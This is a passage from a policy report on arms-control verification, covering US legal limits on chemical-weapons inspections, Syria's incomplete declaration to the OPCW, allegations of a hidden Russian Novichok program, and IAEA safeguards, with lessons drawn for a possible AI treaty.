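| 80 percent limit for mixtures | Congress | There is no decision to report | Other members | Unclear, since the 30 percent limit was informal |

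The president's power to refuse inspections is the worst of these provisions, because one person can defeat the treaty's strongest inspection right without having to give anyone a specific report. Repeal would be the simplest remedy. If Congress won't repeal it, an AI treaty could require the president to notify the inspectorate in writing within a day of any refusal, name the treaty clause that permits it or admit a breach, and offer another way to answer the inspectors' question.

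The sampling ban needs a different remedy because it applies automatically, without anyone deciding to use it. An AI treaty could state where inspectors may analyse their data and forbid reservations to that rule, even if the rule is in an annex. Governments with real secrets in the data could ask for a jointly controlled laboratory on their own territory, with equipment that the inspectorate has bought and sealed. This would cost more than sending the files abroad, but it would address the reasonable part of Congress's objection.

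A review of American law on 29 April 1997, the day the chemical convention took effect, would have found the sampling ban but not the president's power, which did not exist yet. States should therefore have to submit every later amendment, and the inspectorate should repeat the review each time. The chemical convention already requires members to tell the OPCW about their implementing laws. An AI treaty would also need to specify what happens when a new law conflicts with it, for example by letting other members suspend the matching inspection right until the state repeals the law. However, suspending inspections on both sides would leave each government knowing less about the other.

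## Syria: a declaration that stayed incomplete for twelve years

Syria under President Bashar al-Assad did not need a law allowing it to refuse inspectors in order to hide chemical weapons. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up the chemicals it had declared, but left part of its program out of the declaration. The OPCW noticed gaps within about six months, but its inspectors did not find dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets until May 2026, 17 months after rebels overthrew Assad.

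### The stocks that Syria declared

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed about 1,400 people in Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes. Russia, Assad's ally, then agreed with Washington that Syria would give up its chemical weapons instead. Syria acceded to the convention on 14 September, and it took effect there a month later.

Inspectors had stronger rights in Syria than the convention normally gives them, because the UN Security Council required Syria to let them into any site immediately. The OPCW and the UN each wanted to lead the operation, but they ran it together. Uzumcu (2024), who was the OPCW's director-general during the operation, recalls that more than thirty countries and the European Union paid into a trust fund for it.

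By June 2014, ships had carried about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals out of Syria during its civil war. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), the director-general's monthly report for May 2026, confirms that other countries destroyed all of these chemicals. Inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria declared.

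This was an achievement, because Assad's forces could no longer use any of those chemicals. But it was little evidence that Syria's declaration was complete. An observer in the summer of 2014 knew that Syria had 1,300 tonnes less than before, but not whether it had kept another 10 tonnes or another 300.

### How inspectors tested the list

The director-general set up the Declaration Assessment Team in April 2014 to check whether Syria's declaration was complete. Its experts came from the Technical Secretariat and dealt mainly with Syria's national authority. They interviewed people who had worked in the program, asked for documents, visited sites and took samples. Then they compared the results with the declaration and asked the authority to explain the differences.

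The method got results even while Assad was in power. The OPCW's *Declaration Assessment Team* says this work led Syria to declare or otherwise acknowledge, among other things, another production facility, four more research sites, research on five more warfare agents, several thousand munitions and significant amounts of agent. By October 2024 Syria had amended its declaration 20 times, according to the Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR).

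Some of Syria's admissions replaced a gap in its declaration with a claim that nobody could check. For example, Syria acknowledged that it had used up large quantities of munitions and precursors (the ingredients of warfare agents) in weapons tests. This may well have been true, since weapons programs run tests. But a government that had kept the material could have given the same explanation, and inspectors can't measure chemicals that were supposedly used up years ago.

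Samples helped the team challenge Syria's account of one production plant, but they could not replace a full declaration. Syria had declared the plant but maintained that it had never made chemical weapons there. In 2020 the Secretariat reviewed everything the team had gathered since 2014, including samples, and concluded that Syrian staff had produced nerve agents at the plant, loaded them into weapons, or both. It asked Syria to declare the types and quantities, but Syria did not.

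A trace of nerve agent in an unused plant could have an innocent explanation, since workers might have brought in contaminated equipment from somewhere else. Such an explanation is harder to believe when the quantity is large. In September 2020 inspectors sampled big storage containers at a declared site and found an undiluted warfare agent. The Secretariat told Syria that this might mean undeclared production, and Syria gave no explanation that the Secretariat accepted. But inspectors couldn't determine from the samples how many tonnes the containers had once held or where the contents had gone.

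The Secretariat has raised 26 issues of this kind since 2014 and had closed seven by May 2026. It says the other 19 involve large quantities of agents and munitions that Syria may not have declared or that inspectors have not verified.

### The 90-day demand and the loss of voting rights

The best evidence that Syria had kept chemical weapons came from their use. In April 2020 a separate OPCW group, the Investigation and Identification Team, reported on three attacks in March 2017 on the town of Ltamenah. It found reasonable grounds to believe that Assad's air force had dropped sarin twice and chlorine once. Abdulghany explains in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* that the OPCW's Executive Council inferred that Syria's earlier declaration and destruction had not covered the whole program. If Syria had given up all its sarin in 2014, its air force could have dropped sarin in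 2017 only if somebody had made more, which would also have been a violation.

On 9 July 2020 the Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities where it had developed, made and stored the weapons used at Ltamenah, declare all the chemical weapons it still had, and resolve every outstanding issue in its original declaration. Syria had done none of this when the deadline passed in October.

In April 2021 the OPCW's members voted to suspend some of Syria's rights. The vote was 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, and Russia, China and Iran were among those against, according to the Oman Observer. The OPCW had never suspended a member's rights before, according to Newsday. Syria lost its vote, its right to stand for the Executive Council and its right to hold office in the organisation. It could still attend meetings and submit documents, and it still had to admit inspectors.

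The demand had little chance of working because Assad's government denied the attacks and couldn't declare where it had stored the sarin for Ltamenah without admitting that it had used sarin there. That admission could also have helped prosecutors. If Syria refused, the OPCW could only take away its votes in the organization, a weak penalty for a government fighting for its survival.

The OPCW also could not rely on the Security Council for stronger pressure, because Russia had a veto. The United States launched air strikes after chemical attacks in 2017 and 2018. The strikes punished the use of chemical weapons, so Assad could try to avoid further strikes by not using the weapons again while keeping his stock secret.

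The terms of the suspension probably didn't help. Syria could recover its rights only after completing all three measures, so opening one site or settling five issues would have restored none of them. A staged offer might have achieved a little more, although a government determined to protect its remaining weapons would have made minor admissions, taken the rewards and disclosed nothing further.

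Syria also slowed the Declaration Assessment Team by refusing a visa to its lead technical expert after a round of consultations in February 2021. The next full round, the 25th, did not take place until 2023.

In July 2021 Syria reported that an Israeli air strike had destroyed two chlorine cylinders linked to an attack on the town of Douma. Inspectors had told Syria not to move the cylinders, and had last seen them about 60 kilometres from where Syria said they were destroyed.

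By then inspectors had known for years that the declaration was incomplete. They could prove it in particular places, often well enough to make Syria amend the declaration, but they couldn't prove what remained or where it was. They also had no power to search the country or question an officer without the government's consent, despite what the Security Council had written about access. No state asked for a challenge inspection.

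### What the new government's cooperation uncovered

Rebels took Damascus in December 2024, and Syria's obligations under the convention passed to the new government. OPCW teams began visiting sites in March 2025. In October Syria set up a new national authority, and the OPCW resumed a continuous presence in the country.

Syria had declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons. The Secretariat now has information suggesting that more than 100 others may have been involved. By late May 2026 it had visited a little over 20 of these and thought Syria might have to declare at least four. Some of the suspected locations may have been offices or stores that played a minor part, rather than hidden stockpiles.

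The table compares the team's work under Assad, up to its 25th visit, with the work since the change of government.

| Evidence | Under Assad, from April 2014 | Under the new government, from March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | More than 160 | 19 by May 2026 |
| Interviews | More than 70 | Several rounds with former weapons experts |
| Visits | More than 40 to weapons-related sites | More than 20 locations by May 2026 |
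| Documents from Syria | More than 100 | More than 60,000 pages by June 2026 |

Inspectors took far fewer samples than before but found much more, probably because they now had help deciding where to look. On 15 January 2026 the new authority gave them 34 sealed boxes of documents containing more than 50,000 pages, and in March it gave them three more boxes. Some of Assad's former weapons experts also began to talk.

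Laboratory work was still useful once inspectors reached the right place. In August 2025 they sampled decaying barrels that had been buried, and the laboratory found a warfare agent and its breakdown product. They took four more samples from the barrels in January 2026 and found a second agent. Chemical evidence can therefore still be detected after years in the ground, if somebody tells inspectors where to look.

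The largest find came in May 2026, when a team visited undeclared locations in the northern coastal area and central Syria. Al-Bab (2026), a website about the Arab world, relays a Reuters report that Syrian teams working with inspectors found more than 70 rockets and aerial bombs, ingredients for sarin, hexamine (a stabilising ingredient), and equipment for mixing and storing chemicals. Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that the rockets included the type Assad's forces used at Ghouta.

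Only a state can amend its own declaration, so inspectors had to wait until 15 June for Syria to declare what it and the inspectors had found together. Syria added a production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, empty munitions and two storage sites, according to the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), a transcript of a Security Council meeting in September. Inspectors then checked the inventories and verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in August.

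On 24 November, the OPCW's new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told its annual conference that the organisation had verified the destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria for the first time since 2014. She also announced that in early November inspectors had identified what they believe is equipment for making or using chemical weapons (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*).

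The 42 bombs were empty. As ThePrint explains, they belonged to "category three", which covers unfilled munitions and equipment for releasing chemical weapons. The convention bans such munitions even when empty, so Syria should have declared them in 2013. But destroying them doesn't help much to answer the main question of how much warfare agent Assad's government made and what became of it. In September 2026, 19 issues were still open, the same number as in March.

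That number is a poor measure of progress. Between March and September, Syria handed over thousands of pages, declared a new production facility and destroyed the bombs, but the Secretariat closed no issues. A newly discovered plant has to fit into an account of what the whole program produced, and may raise new questions about where its ingredients came from.

### Evidence that disappeared anyway

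In August 2025 some of Assad's former experts told inspectors about 75 undeclared gas cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The cylinders might have counted as chemical weapons. The Secretariat advised the new national authority to keep them where they were, and both sides postponed a visit to the base because the area wasn't safe.

The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reports that on 4 January 2026 Syria sent the security information the inspectors needed. When they arrived on 27 January, the cylinders were gone, and officials from the national authority said they didn't know where they were. The next day Syria said that somebody had removed the cylinders on 24 December and that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. At the scrapyard, inspectors saw parts that might have come from gas cylinders. The Syrian army opened an investigation.

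The explanation may be innocent, because a commander could have sold the cylinders as scrap metal without knowing what they were. Under Assad, the same events would have looked like deliberate obstruction, and perhaps would have been. Either way, inspectors lost the chance to sample intact cylinders five months after learning of them, even though the government said it wanted to help.

Other evidence has been lost for reasons outside Syria's control. Israel bombed known chemical weapons sites after Assad fell, saying it wanted to keep the weapons from radicals. In March 2026 the OPCW evacuated its team because of the American and Israeli war against Iran. Flatoff (2026), in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, quotes Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, as doubting that a "100-percent accurate declaration" will ever be possible. He is probably right, because people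 have died, files have burned, and nobody can sample a building that an air strike has destroyed.

### Was the process political?

L'Orient Today reports that Assad's government and Russia repeatedly denied that Syria had used chemical weapons. Russia, whose own compliance other states dispute, has continued its criticism since Assad fell. It told the Security Council in September 2026 that the Secretariat had spent more than ten years artificially prolonging the dispute to pressure Syria. It also doubted that the recent finds belonged to Assad's government, because armed groups had held much of the country and some had used chemical weapons.

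Syria's own amendments prove that its original declaration was badly incomplete. Assad's government acknowledged several thousand more munitions and another production plant while it was still in power and had every reason to protect itself. Its admissions refute the claim that inspectors invented the gaps, and accepting them doesn't require trusting the OPCW or the new government.

Russia's doubts about who owned the recent finds are more plausible for the rockets than for the aerial bombs. The Islamic State used chemical weapons in Syria, and the new president, Ahmad al-Sharaa, once led insurgents against Assad and has an interest in blaming him. A rocket fired from the ground might have changed hands, but the rebels had no air force and so had little use for aerial bombs. Assad's forces also held the coast throughout the war. Inspectors should be able to say more about who made the weapons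 once they have analysed the thousands of pages of documents they found during the same visits.

Fernando Arias, who was still director-general in May 2026, said the discoveries confirmed what the Secretariat had been saying since 2014. According to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*, he said the former government had "unsuccessfully attempted to mislead the secretariat". That wording overstates the failure, because although the inspectors never accepted the declaration, Assad kept the bombs for as long as he was in power.

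Russia has a better case when it complains that the voting was political, because governments did tend to support or oppose Syria according to their alliances. In November 2025 the members changed the procedure so that the Executive Council could take progress into account. In July 2026 the Council restored Syria's rights by consensus, although Syria had not met the conditions set in 2021. The day before, the United States had announced that it would remove Syria from its list of state sponsors of terrorism. The same states probably would not have restored Syria's rights with 19 issues still open if Assad had still been president.

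The Council had good reason to treat the two governments differently, because one had obstructed inspectors and the other was opening sites and handing over files. It also left Syria's duties in place. Still, a future government accused of hiding something can cite this decision as evidence that the conditions for relief depend on who is asking. An inspectorate can protect itself by keeping its technical findings separate from its members' decisions about punishment. The Secretariat largely did this by continuing to report 19 open issues while the Council restored Syria's vote.

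### How far Syria is a guide

Syria is a single, unusual case. Its government used the weapons it was hiding, so investigators had victims and impact sites to examine. The country was poor and isolated, and the Security Council had given inspectors exceptional access on paper. These conditions should have made concealment harder than it would be for a major power at peace. But the war gave officials a believable reason to postpone visits, and a permanent member of the Security Council protected the government.

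Syria is also an unrepresentative example of what happens when inspectors have doubts. The world learned about the bombs because the government fell and its successor wanted to expose it. Most governments that inspectors suspect stay in power, so nobody finds out which suspicions were wrong.

Before the 2003 invasion, Iraq also couldn't account for all the chemical and biological weapons it had once made, and the United States and Britain treated the gaps as signs of a hidden arsenal. American investigators later found no stockpiles, only old, abandoned munitions. Iraq had secretly destroyed some of its weapons in 1991 without keeping adequate records, and UN inspectors had supervised the destruction of most of its declared chemical weapons over the next few years. Inspectors were right that neither country's account added up, but the missing items in Syria included real weapons, while Iraq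 mostly lacked paperwork. An unresolved discrepancy is therefore a reason to withhold confidence in a declaration, but inspectors can't use it to judge how large a hidden program is.

The inference from the Ltamenah attacks could carry over to AI. If a government used a model that its declared chips couldn't have trained, other states could conclude that it had undeclared chips without finding them. They would have to rule out stolen weights, a better algorithm or a model bought from someone else, so the inference would be weaker than the one from sarin. Most AI systems also leave less evidence of their use than a nerve agent does, especially if an intelligence agency uses them only for its own analysis.

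Physical traces would help inspectors of AI programs even less than they helped in Syria, because a deleted training job leaves no residue like the warfare agent in Syria's buried barrels. Inspectors would have to rely earlier and more heavily on purchase records, logs and former staff. In Syria, inspectors got most of the documents only after the government changed, so an AI agreement should require states to deposit sealed copies of such records outside their control while the work is going on.

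## Russia: allegations of a hidden program in a state that is hard to compel

Russia declared more chemical weapons than any other country and destroyed all of them while OPCW inspectors watched. Several governments say it also kept a smaller program that it never declared. Inspectors can't check this the way they are now checking Syria's program, because Russia's government is still in power and its files are closed. The public evidence comes from victims, battlefields and foreign intelligence services.

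### The stock that Russia destroyed

The convention took effect for Russia in December 1997, and Russia filed its first declaration the following March. The declaration listed former weapons plants, storage sites, one development facility and almost 40,000 metric tons of warfare agent, according to the U.S. State Department's *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2022). Russia destroyed the stock at seven plants, the last of which, at Kizner in the Udmurt Republic, finished in September 2017. OPCW (2017) put the total destroyed at 39,967 metric tons.

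At the closing ceremony, the OPCW's deputy head described the destruction as the end of all stockpiles "declared by the Russian Federation" (Rao, 2017, *Ceremony marking the closure of Kizner Chemical Weapons Destruction Facility*). The word "declared" was necessary because, as in Syria, destroying the declared stock couldn't show that the declaration was complete. An assassin needs very little nerve agent, and one kilogram is about a forty-millionth of the declared stock, so nobody would have noticed it missing even if Russia had taken it from a declared store.

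The main suspicion concerns the Novichok nerve agents, which Soviet chemists developed in the 1970s and 1980s. The State Department thinks the chemists very probably designed them to escape Western detection and get around arms control. In 2017 the agents were not on the convention's schedules, but Russia still had to declare any it held as weapons, because the convention covers every toxic chemical a state intends to use for harm.

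### The poisonings

On 4 March 2018, five months after Kizner finished its work, a nerve agent nearly killed Sergei Skripal and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. Skripal was a former Russian officer who had spied for Britain. British scientists identified the nerve agent as a Novichok. Britain asked the OPCW for technical assistance visits, in which its experts help a government investigate. After two visits, the OPCW confirmed the identification but did not say who had made or used the poison.

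British investigators built the case against Russia by identifying officers of Russian military intelligence and publishing video of them. The same poison, from a perfume bottle, later killed a British woman, Dawn Sturgess, in nearby Amesbury. Rampling's *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* says that an independent British inquiry concluded in December 2025 that Russia was responsible for her death. Chemical analysis alone could not have proved Russia's responsibility. In May 2018 the Czech president, Miloš Zeman, said that a Czech laboratory had made a small amount of a similar agent and destroyed it.

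Alexei Navalny, the best-known opponent of President Vladimir Putin, fell ill on a flight from Tomsk on 20 August 2020. Doctors in Omsk treated him, and two days later he was flown to a hospital in Berlin. *45 OPCW States Demand Answers About Navalny* (Quinn, 2021) describes how German experts identified a Novichok-type agent and an OPCW team then collected its own samples. The OPCW confirmed the findings of German, French and Swedish laboratories. The agent was not on any of the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules of controlled chemicals, even though members had added two families of similar chemicals in 2019.

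Governments again assigned the blame. The United States blames officers of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, which had followed Navalny in Tomsk. Russia maintains the samples from Omsk contained no nerve agent.

Navalny recovered, returned to Russia and died in an Arctic prison in February 2024. Two years later, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that their laboratories had found epibatidine, a toxin from South American frogs, in samples from his body. Meduza's *Scientists in five European countries confirmed that Alexey Navalny was killed* (2026) reports that the samples were smuggled out of Russia. The OPCW did not analyse them. Its director-general confirmed only that, under the law, a toxin used to kill is a chemical weapon, whether it is natural or synthetic.

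Five national laboratories are unlikely to have misidentified the same toxin, but their agreement doesn't show what happened to the samples before they arrived. *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (Government of Sweden, 2026) notes that epibatidine doesn't occur naturally in Russia. That is weak evidence against any particular suspect, because chemists have been able to make it since the 1990s. Navalny's imprisonment is stronger evidence, since Russian officials controlled who could reach him. In *Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski* (2026), Korczynski told the OPCW's Executive Council on Germany's behalf that "we know now" Russia had poisoned Navalny twice. For the second poisoning, the Council had to rely on the five governments both to identify the toxin and to determine who was responsible.

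### Chemical use in Ukraine

By March 2026 the OPCW had made three technical visits to Ukraine and confirmed CS, a tear gas, in several battlefield samples. The convention allows police to use CS against rioters but forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare. The OPCW has no mandate to determine which side used it.

The U.S. State Department's *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2024) blames Russian forces. Ukraine also accuses them of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, and the United States endorsed that accusation in May 2024. Babel's *Russia was again not accepted into the Executive Council* reports that Ukraine had counted more than 4,613 alleged chemical attacks by November 2024. Three visits can't confirm that many attacks, but the samples make it hard to dismiss every report as propaganda.

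The OPCW has confirmed chemicals in victims and on battlefields. FDD's *Russia's Alleged Use of Chemical Weapon To Murder Alexei Navalny* (2026), from a Washington research institute, overstates this by crediting the OPCW with findings of "an ongoing Russian chemical weapons program". If Russian officers used Novichok in 2018 and 2020, Russia either kept some or could still make it, and its declaration was probably incomplete. But that could mean a few bottles in a safe or a large program with its own production plant, and outsiders must rely on intelligence claims to judge which.

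### An institute with civilian and military work

The most specific of these claims concerns GosNIIOKhT, the State Scientific Research Institute of Organic Chemistry and Technology, which developed the Novichok agents. The State Department claimed in 2022 that the institute had expanded its research and testing since 2016, and that it and two military institutes were helping to develop chemical weapons.

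GosNIIOKhT also had a legitimate role. The EU's October 2020 sanctions listing described it as responsible for destroying the chemical weapons that Russia inherited from the Soviet Union. The institute came under the Ministry of Industry and Trade, which is also Russia's national authority under the convention. The ministry would therefore have had to report any secret weapons work at its own institute.

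The public evidence that weapons research continued there is thin. The State Department's unclassified report gives no source for the expansion. *Russia's Normalization of Chemical Weapons Use as a Future International Challenge*, from the Israeli research institute INSS, states that GosNIIOKhT also synthesises epibatidine, but cites nothing. In July 2026 the EU sanctioned six Russians over the development of epibatidine as a weapon. Eunews' *The EU Council imposes sanctions on six people involved in Navalny's poisoning* (2026) describes them as scientists and researchers in the military sector. The sanctions show that EU governments found the evidence persuasive, but they don't let anyone else test it. GosNIIOKhT's past makes the claim plausible, but would also make it an obvious suspect if the real work were somewhere else.

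Russia has a legal argument for leaving such places out of its declaration. Article III requires states to declare facilities they have used since 1946 "primarily for" developing chemical weapons. Russia applies the phrase narrowly, so an institute that spent a fifth of its time on weapons could go undeclared. The United States thinks every development site should be declared. Russia's reading has some basis, because the words are in the convention and, according to Trapp, members had not settled the definition when the convention took effect.

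Russia has also declared that it does research on Schedule 1 chemicals to protect against them, but it has not declared the special facility that a state must declare if it makes them for that purpose. The State Department has questions about this. There may be an innocent explanation, such as research on old samples.

An AI treaty that covered data centers used "primarily" for military work would have the same gap. An institute could train commercial models for ten months of the year and a targeting model for the other two, and truthfully report that its work was mainly civilian. A chip count would avoid this problem too.

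### The request for clarification

Article IX of the convention lets a member ask another to explain anything that raises doubts about its compliance, and the member asked must answer within ten days. The United States raised its doubts with Russia privately in 2002, 2003 and 2006, and proposed expert talks that never took place.

On 1 October 2020, after Navalny's first poisoning, Russia invited the OPCW to send experts to work with Russian specialists on the samples from Omsk. The OPCW proposed its standard terms for a visit, but Russia did not accept them and the talks stalled. In a statement circulated by the OPCW, Russia later complained that it had offered to work "collaboratively, honestly, and transparently". The terms mattered because a government that supplies the samples and joins in the analysis has two chances to influence the result.

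On 5 October 2021, 45 states formally asked what Russia had done to investigate the poisoning and why it couldn't accept the standard terms. Russia replied two days later with more than 230 pages, mostly old correspondence, and questions of its own for Britain, France, Germany, Sweden and the OPCW. It asked why they were hiding the agent's formula from Russian experts. It also asked about traces of a chemical on a water bottle that one of Navalny's colleagues had bought. Russia's ambassador to the OPCW, Alexander Shulgin, called the reply "worthy and legally calibrated". Germany responded that the traces on the bottle matched those in Navalny's body, and that Russia had answered none of the 45 states' questions in its 230 pages.

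Russia (2021) then circulated an assessment of the answers to its questions. Three days later the 45 states sent a second note objecting to Russia's answers. The states could have asked the director-general to form an expert group or called for a special session of the Executive Council, but there is no public sign that they did either.

Russia had a reasonable complaint about the formula, since it is hard to rebut a finding without seeing the data. According to a statement the OPCW circulated, Russia said its law didn't allow it to open a criminal case until it had finished a preliminary inquiry, for which it needed evidence held by other governments. But Russian doctors had treated Navalny for two days and, as Britain pointed out, could have taken their own samples.

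In March 2026, the five European governments used a stronger procedure, sending their questions about epibatidine through the Executive Council. Russia's answer is in the OPCW's *Circulation of the Response by the Russian Federation* (2026), dated eight days after the request. The OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) shows that France was still pursuing the matter in May.

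### Russia's denial and its accusations against Ukraine

Russia denies all of these allegations. Shulgin's successor, Vladimir Tarabrin, said of the epibatidine statement, "We categorically rejected the absurd insinuations against us." Meduza's *Russia formally rejects Navalny poisoning allegations* (2026) reports that he also thought the OPCW should not discuss epibatidine, because toxins fall under the separate convention on biological weapons. TASS, the Russian state news agency, published a broader complaint that the West relies on allegedly classified information and keeps "inventing exotic versions of poisoning".

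The complaint about secrecy is partly justified, because outsiders can't check most of the intelligence. But Tarabrin's legal argument is wrong. A substance can fall under both treaties, and Schedule 1 of the chemical convention includes two natural toxins, ricin and saxitoxin.

Russia also accuses Ukraine of using chemical weapons. FDD (2025) describes a Russian claim to have found a cache of Ukrainian chemical munitions in the occupied village of Illinka. *Россия ждет реакции ОЗХО на нарушения Украиной конвенции о запрещении химоружия* (Алешин, 2026) reports a claim that Ukrainian forces fired chloropicrin munitions in January and April 2026, which mirrors Ukraine's accusation against Russia. In July 2025 Russia asked the OPCW for a technical visit to examine its evidence. According to *Следствие везли* (Фенин, 2026), the two sides were still discussing legal and technical questions in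 March 2026, and Russia now hopes for a visit in 2027. The OPCW has not publicly confirmed Russia's claims, but it can't ignore them, since Ukraine got its visits through the same kind of request.

### Lost votes and sanctions

Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council in November 2023 and has failed three times to regain it. It received 56 votes in 2024 and, according to TASS's *Russia unable to regain OPCW Executive Council seat*, 51 in 2025. In November 2026 it received 46, while Poland received 117 and Estonia 111, according to the Ukrainian agency УНН's *Россия в четвёртый раз подряд не вошла в Исполнительный совет ОЗХО* (2026).

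Tarabrin objected that countries with shared military and political interests now hold more than a third of the Council, according to Теляшев (2026), in *Более трети мест в совете ОЗХО заняли страны с единым политическим интересом*. He has a point about their influence, because important decisions need two-thirds of the Council and a bloc of that size could stop them. But Russia lost ordinary elections and still votes at the annual conference, which Syria could not do while its rights were suspended.

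The United States imposed four rounds of sanctions on Russia over chemical weapons between August 2018 and August 2021. To have them lifted, Russia must stop using chemical weapons, give reliable assurances that it will not use them again and allow inspections on its territory. As of the State Department's 2022 report, it had met none of these conditions. The full-scale invasion of Ukraine has brought much heavier sanctions, so the threat of another round over chemical weapons probably puts little pressure on Russia.

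### Why Syria lost its vote and Russia didn't

| | Syria under Assad | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evidence | Attack sites, victims, and samples from inside weapons facilities | Victims in Britain and Germany, smuggled samples, Ukrainian battlefields |
| Access | Dozens of visits, despite delays and a refused visa | Inspectors at declared sites, but no agreed visit over Navalny |
| Allies | Depended on Russia's veto in the Security Council | Has its own veto |
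| Cost of punishment | Low for most other governments | High, because Russia has nuclear weapons and could leave the treaty |

The evidence against Russia is better than the evidence against Syria in one respect, because some victims reached countries with excellent laboratories within hours or days. It identifies the poison but shows very little about where it was made. In Syria, inspectors could compare samples from a plant with what the government had declared about it.

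In 2017 Russia used its UN Security Council veto to block the renewal of a joint UN-OPCW investigation that had blamed Assad's forces for four attacks. No country has a veto in the OPCW, and in 2018 its members responded by giving the Technical Secretariat the job of identifying the culprits in Syria. That mandate doesn't extend to Russia or Ukraine. According to the OPCW, its director-general told its Executive Council in March 2026 that members would have to decide case by case on any similar arrangement elsewhere.

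Members could also suspend some of Russia's rights, as FDD recommends if Russia refuses an investigation. The vote would be close. A suspension needs two-thirds of the votes cast, not counting abstentions. If the 46 governments that backed Russia in November 2026 all voted against it, 92 would have to vote in favour, and only 87 voted to suspend Syria. Some governments might also worry that a suspension would lead Russia to leave the convention, since it would keep its duties but have less reason to stay. If it left, inspectors would lose access to its chemical industry as well.

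### Weakening an inspectorate from inside the treaty

Russia has done most of this by using the rights every member has to ask questions, dispute definitions, propose terms for a visit and report a neighbour. An inspectorate can't refuse to deal with such requests just because it suspects the motive, and an honest government facing a false accusation would make some of them too. Russia could send 230 pages of old letters with little effort, but officials in several countries had to read them before they could say that the answers were missing.

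The damage to the OPCW has limits. Members added Novichok agents to Schedule 1 in 2019 despite Russia's earlier objection. SIPRI's *Chemical weapons and security threats* describes lasting polarisation and disinformation over Ukraine, but also reports that members reached consensus on the budget in 2025 after years of disputes. The OPCW's laboratories have continued to identify poisons whenever a cooperative government gave them samples.

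An AI inspectorate would have less evidence if a powerful state behaved this way. The OPCW could examine Skripal and Navalny because they were in countries that invited it in. A secret training run might produce nothing abroad for inspectors to examine, so they would depend much more on visits to the suspected country. If the terms of those visits were still negotiable, the state could invite inspectors, insist on conditions they couldn't accept and then blame them for staying away. Negotiators could prevent this by writing standard terms into the treaty and specifying that a state accepts them by requesting a visit.

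## Testing a declaration against information the government does not control

In the cases against Russia, the most useful evidence came from places Russia didn't control, such as hospitals in England and Germany. The IAEA looks for outside evidence on every state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, including states not under suspicion, and compares it with the state's declaration. It adopted this method after missing a large nuclear weapons program in a country its inspectors visited regularly.

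### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors routinely visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, but could enter only the buildings Iraq had declared. *Deterring Nuclear Proliferation* (Rosenthal, Fishbone and colleagues, 2019) describes how Iraq enriched uranium in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited, and at other sites the agency didn't know about. The full program came to light only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the Security Council gave inspectors almost unlimited access. Hans Blix, then the IAEA's director general, told US senators that safeguards needed "sharper teeth", including access to satellite images and other intelligence.

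The agency's governing board tightened the rules over the next six years. States had been able to finish building a new facility before reporting it, because the report was not due until 60 to 90 days before nuclear material arrived. From 1992 the board wanted states to report a facility as soon as they decided to build it. In 1995 it decided that safeguards should test whether declarations were complete as well as correct. The Additional Protocol followed in 1997.

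An early test came in 1992, when North Korea declared that it had reprocessed a limited number of spent fuel rods, a step that separates plutonium. The IAEA's samples indicated that it had reprocessed more, but couldn't show where the waste was. The United States then supplied satellite images of two undeclared structures that looked like stores for reprocessing waste. Although the images couldn't show what was in the buildings, combined with the samples they gave inspectors a specific place to ask about. North Korea refused to let them in, and in April 1993 the IAEA's board found it in breach of its agreement.

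### How the IAEA evaluates a whole state

The IAEA now combines three streams of information, according to its *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014). The first is what the state reports about itself, and the second is what inspectors and their instruments find. The third is everything else, including trade data, scientific papers, satellite images from about 20 commercial suppliers, and information that other governments volunteer. The first two streams are by far the largest. In 2014 the agency was receiving around 700,000 entries in nuclear accounting reports a year, compared with about 150 reports of refused attempts to buy nuclear goods.

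Analysts look for mismatches between sources of information. If one state reports sending uranium to another, the other should report receiving it. The agency also compares each state's declared depleted uranium with a directory of radiotherapy centres, because some radiotherapy machines contain the metal as shielding. Leaving a machine out of the declaration is probably an oversight, but it reveals a weakness in the state's accounting.

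When something doesn't match, the agency first looks for its own mistakes, such as a mislabelled sample. It then asks the state about the mismatch, and may follow up with a letter, an inspection or a visit under the Additional Protocol. These steps resolve most questions. If the agency is confident enough that a declaration is correct and complete, and has found no sign of hidden activity, it draws what the nonprofit NTI calls the "broader conclusion" that all the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use.

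This approach, called the State-level concept, caused a long argument, and *Lexical History of the State-level Concept* (2021), from the Vienna research centre VCDNP, describes tense discussions after disagreements came to light in 2012. Russia, one of the critics, worried that the IAEA would treat states unequally based on intelligence from their rivals. The agency replied that the approach created no new rights or duties, and said it would judge every state on the same six factual criteria. An AI inspectorate should expect the same complaint, because inspectors who evaluate each country as a whole will look harder at some than at others.

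The IAEA's record with this method is mixed. An Iranian exile group, not the agency, publicly revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and the agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence services. The agency has also never had to find out whether the United States or China has declared everything, because their agreements cover only material in selected facilities. An AI treaty would probably have to begin with those two countries.

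### Proposals for AI

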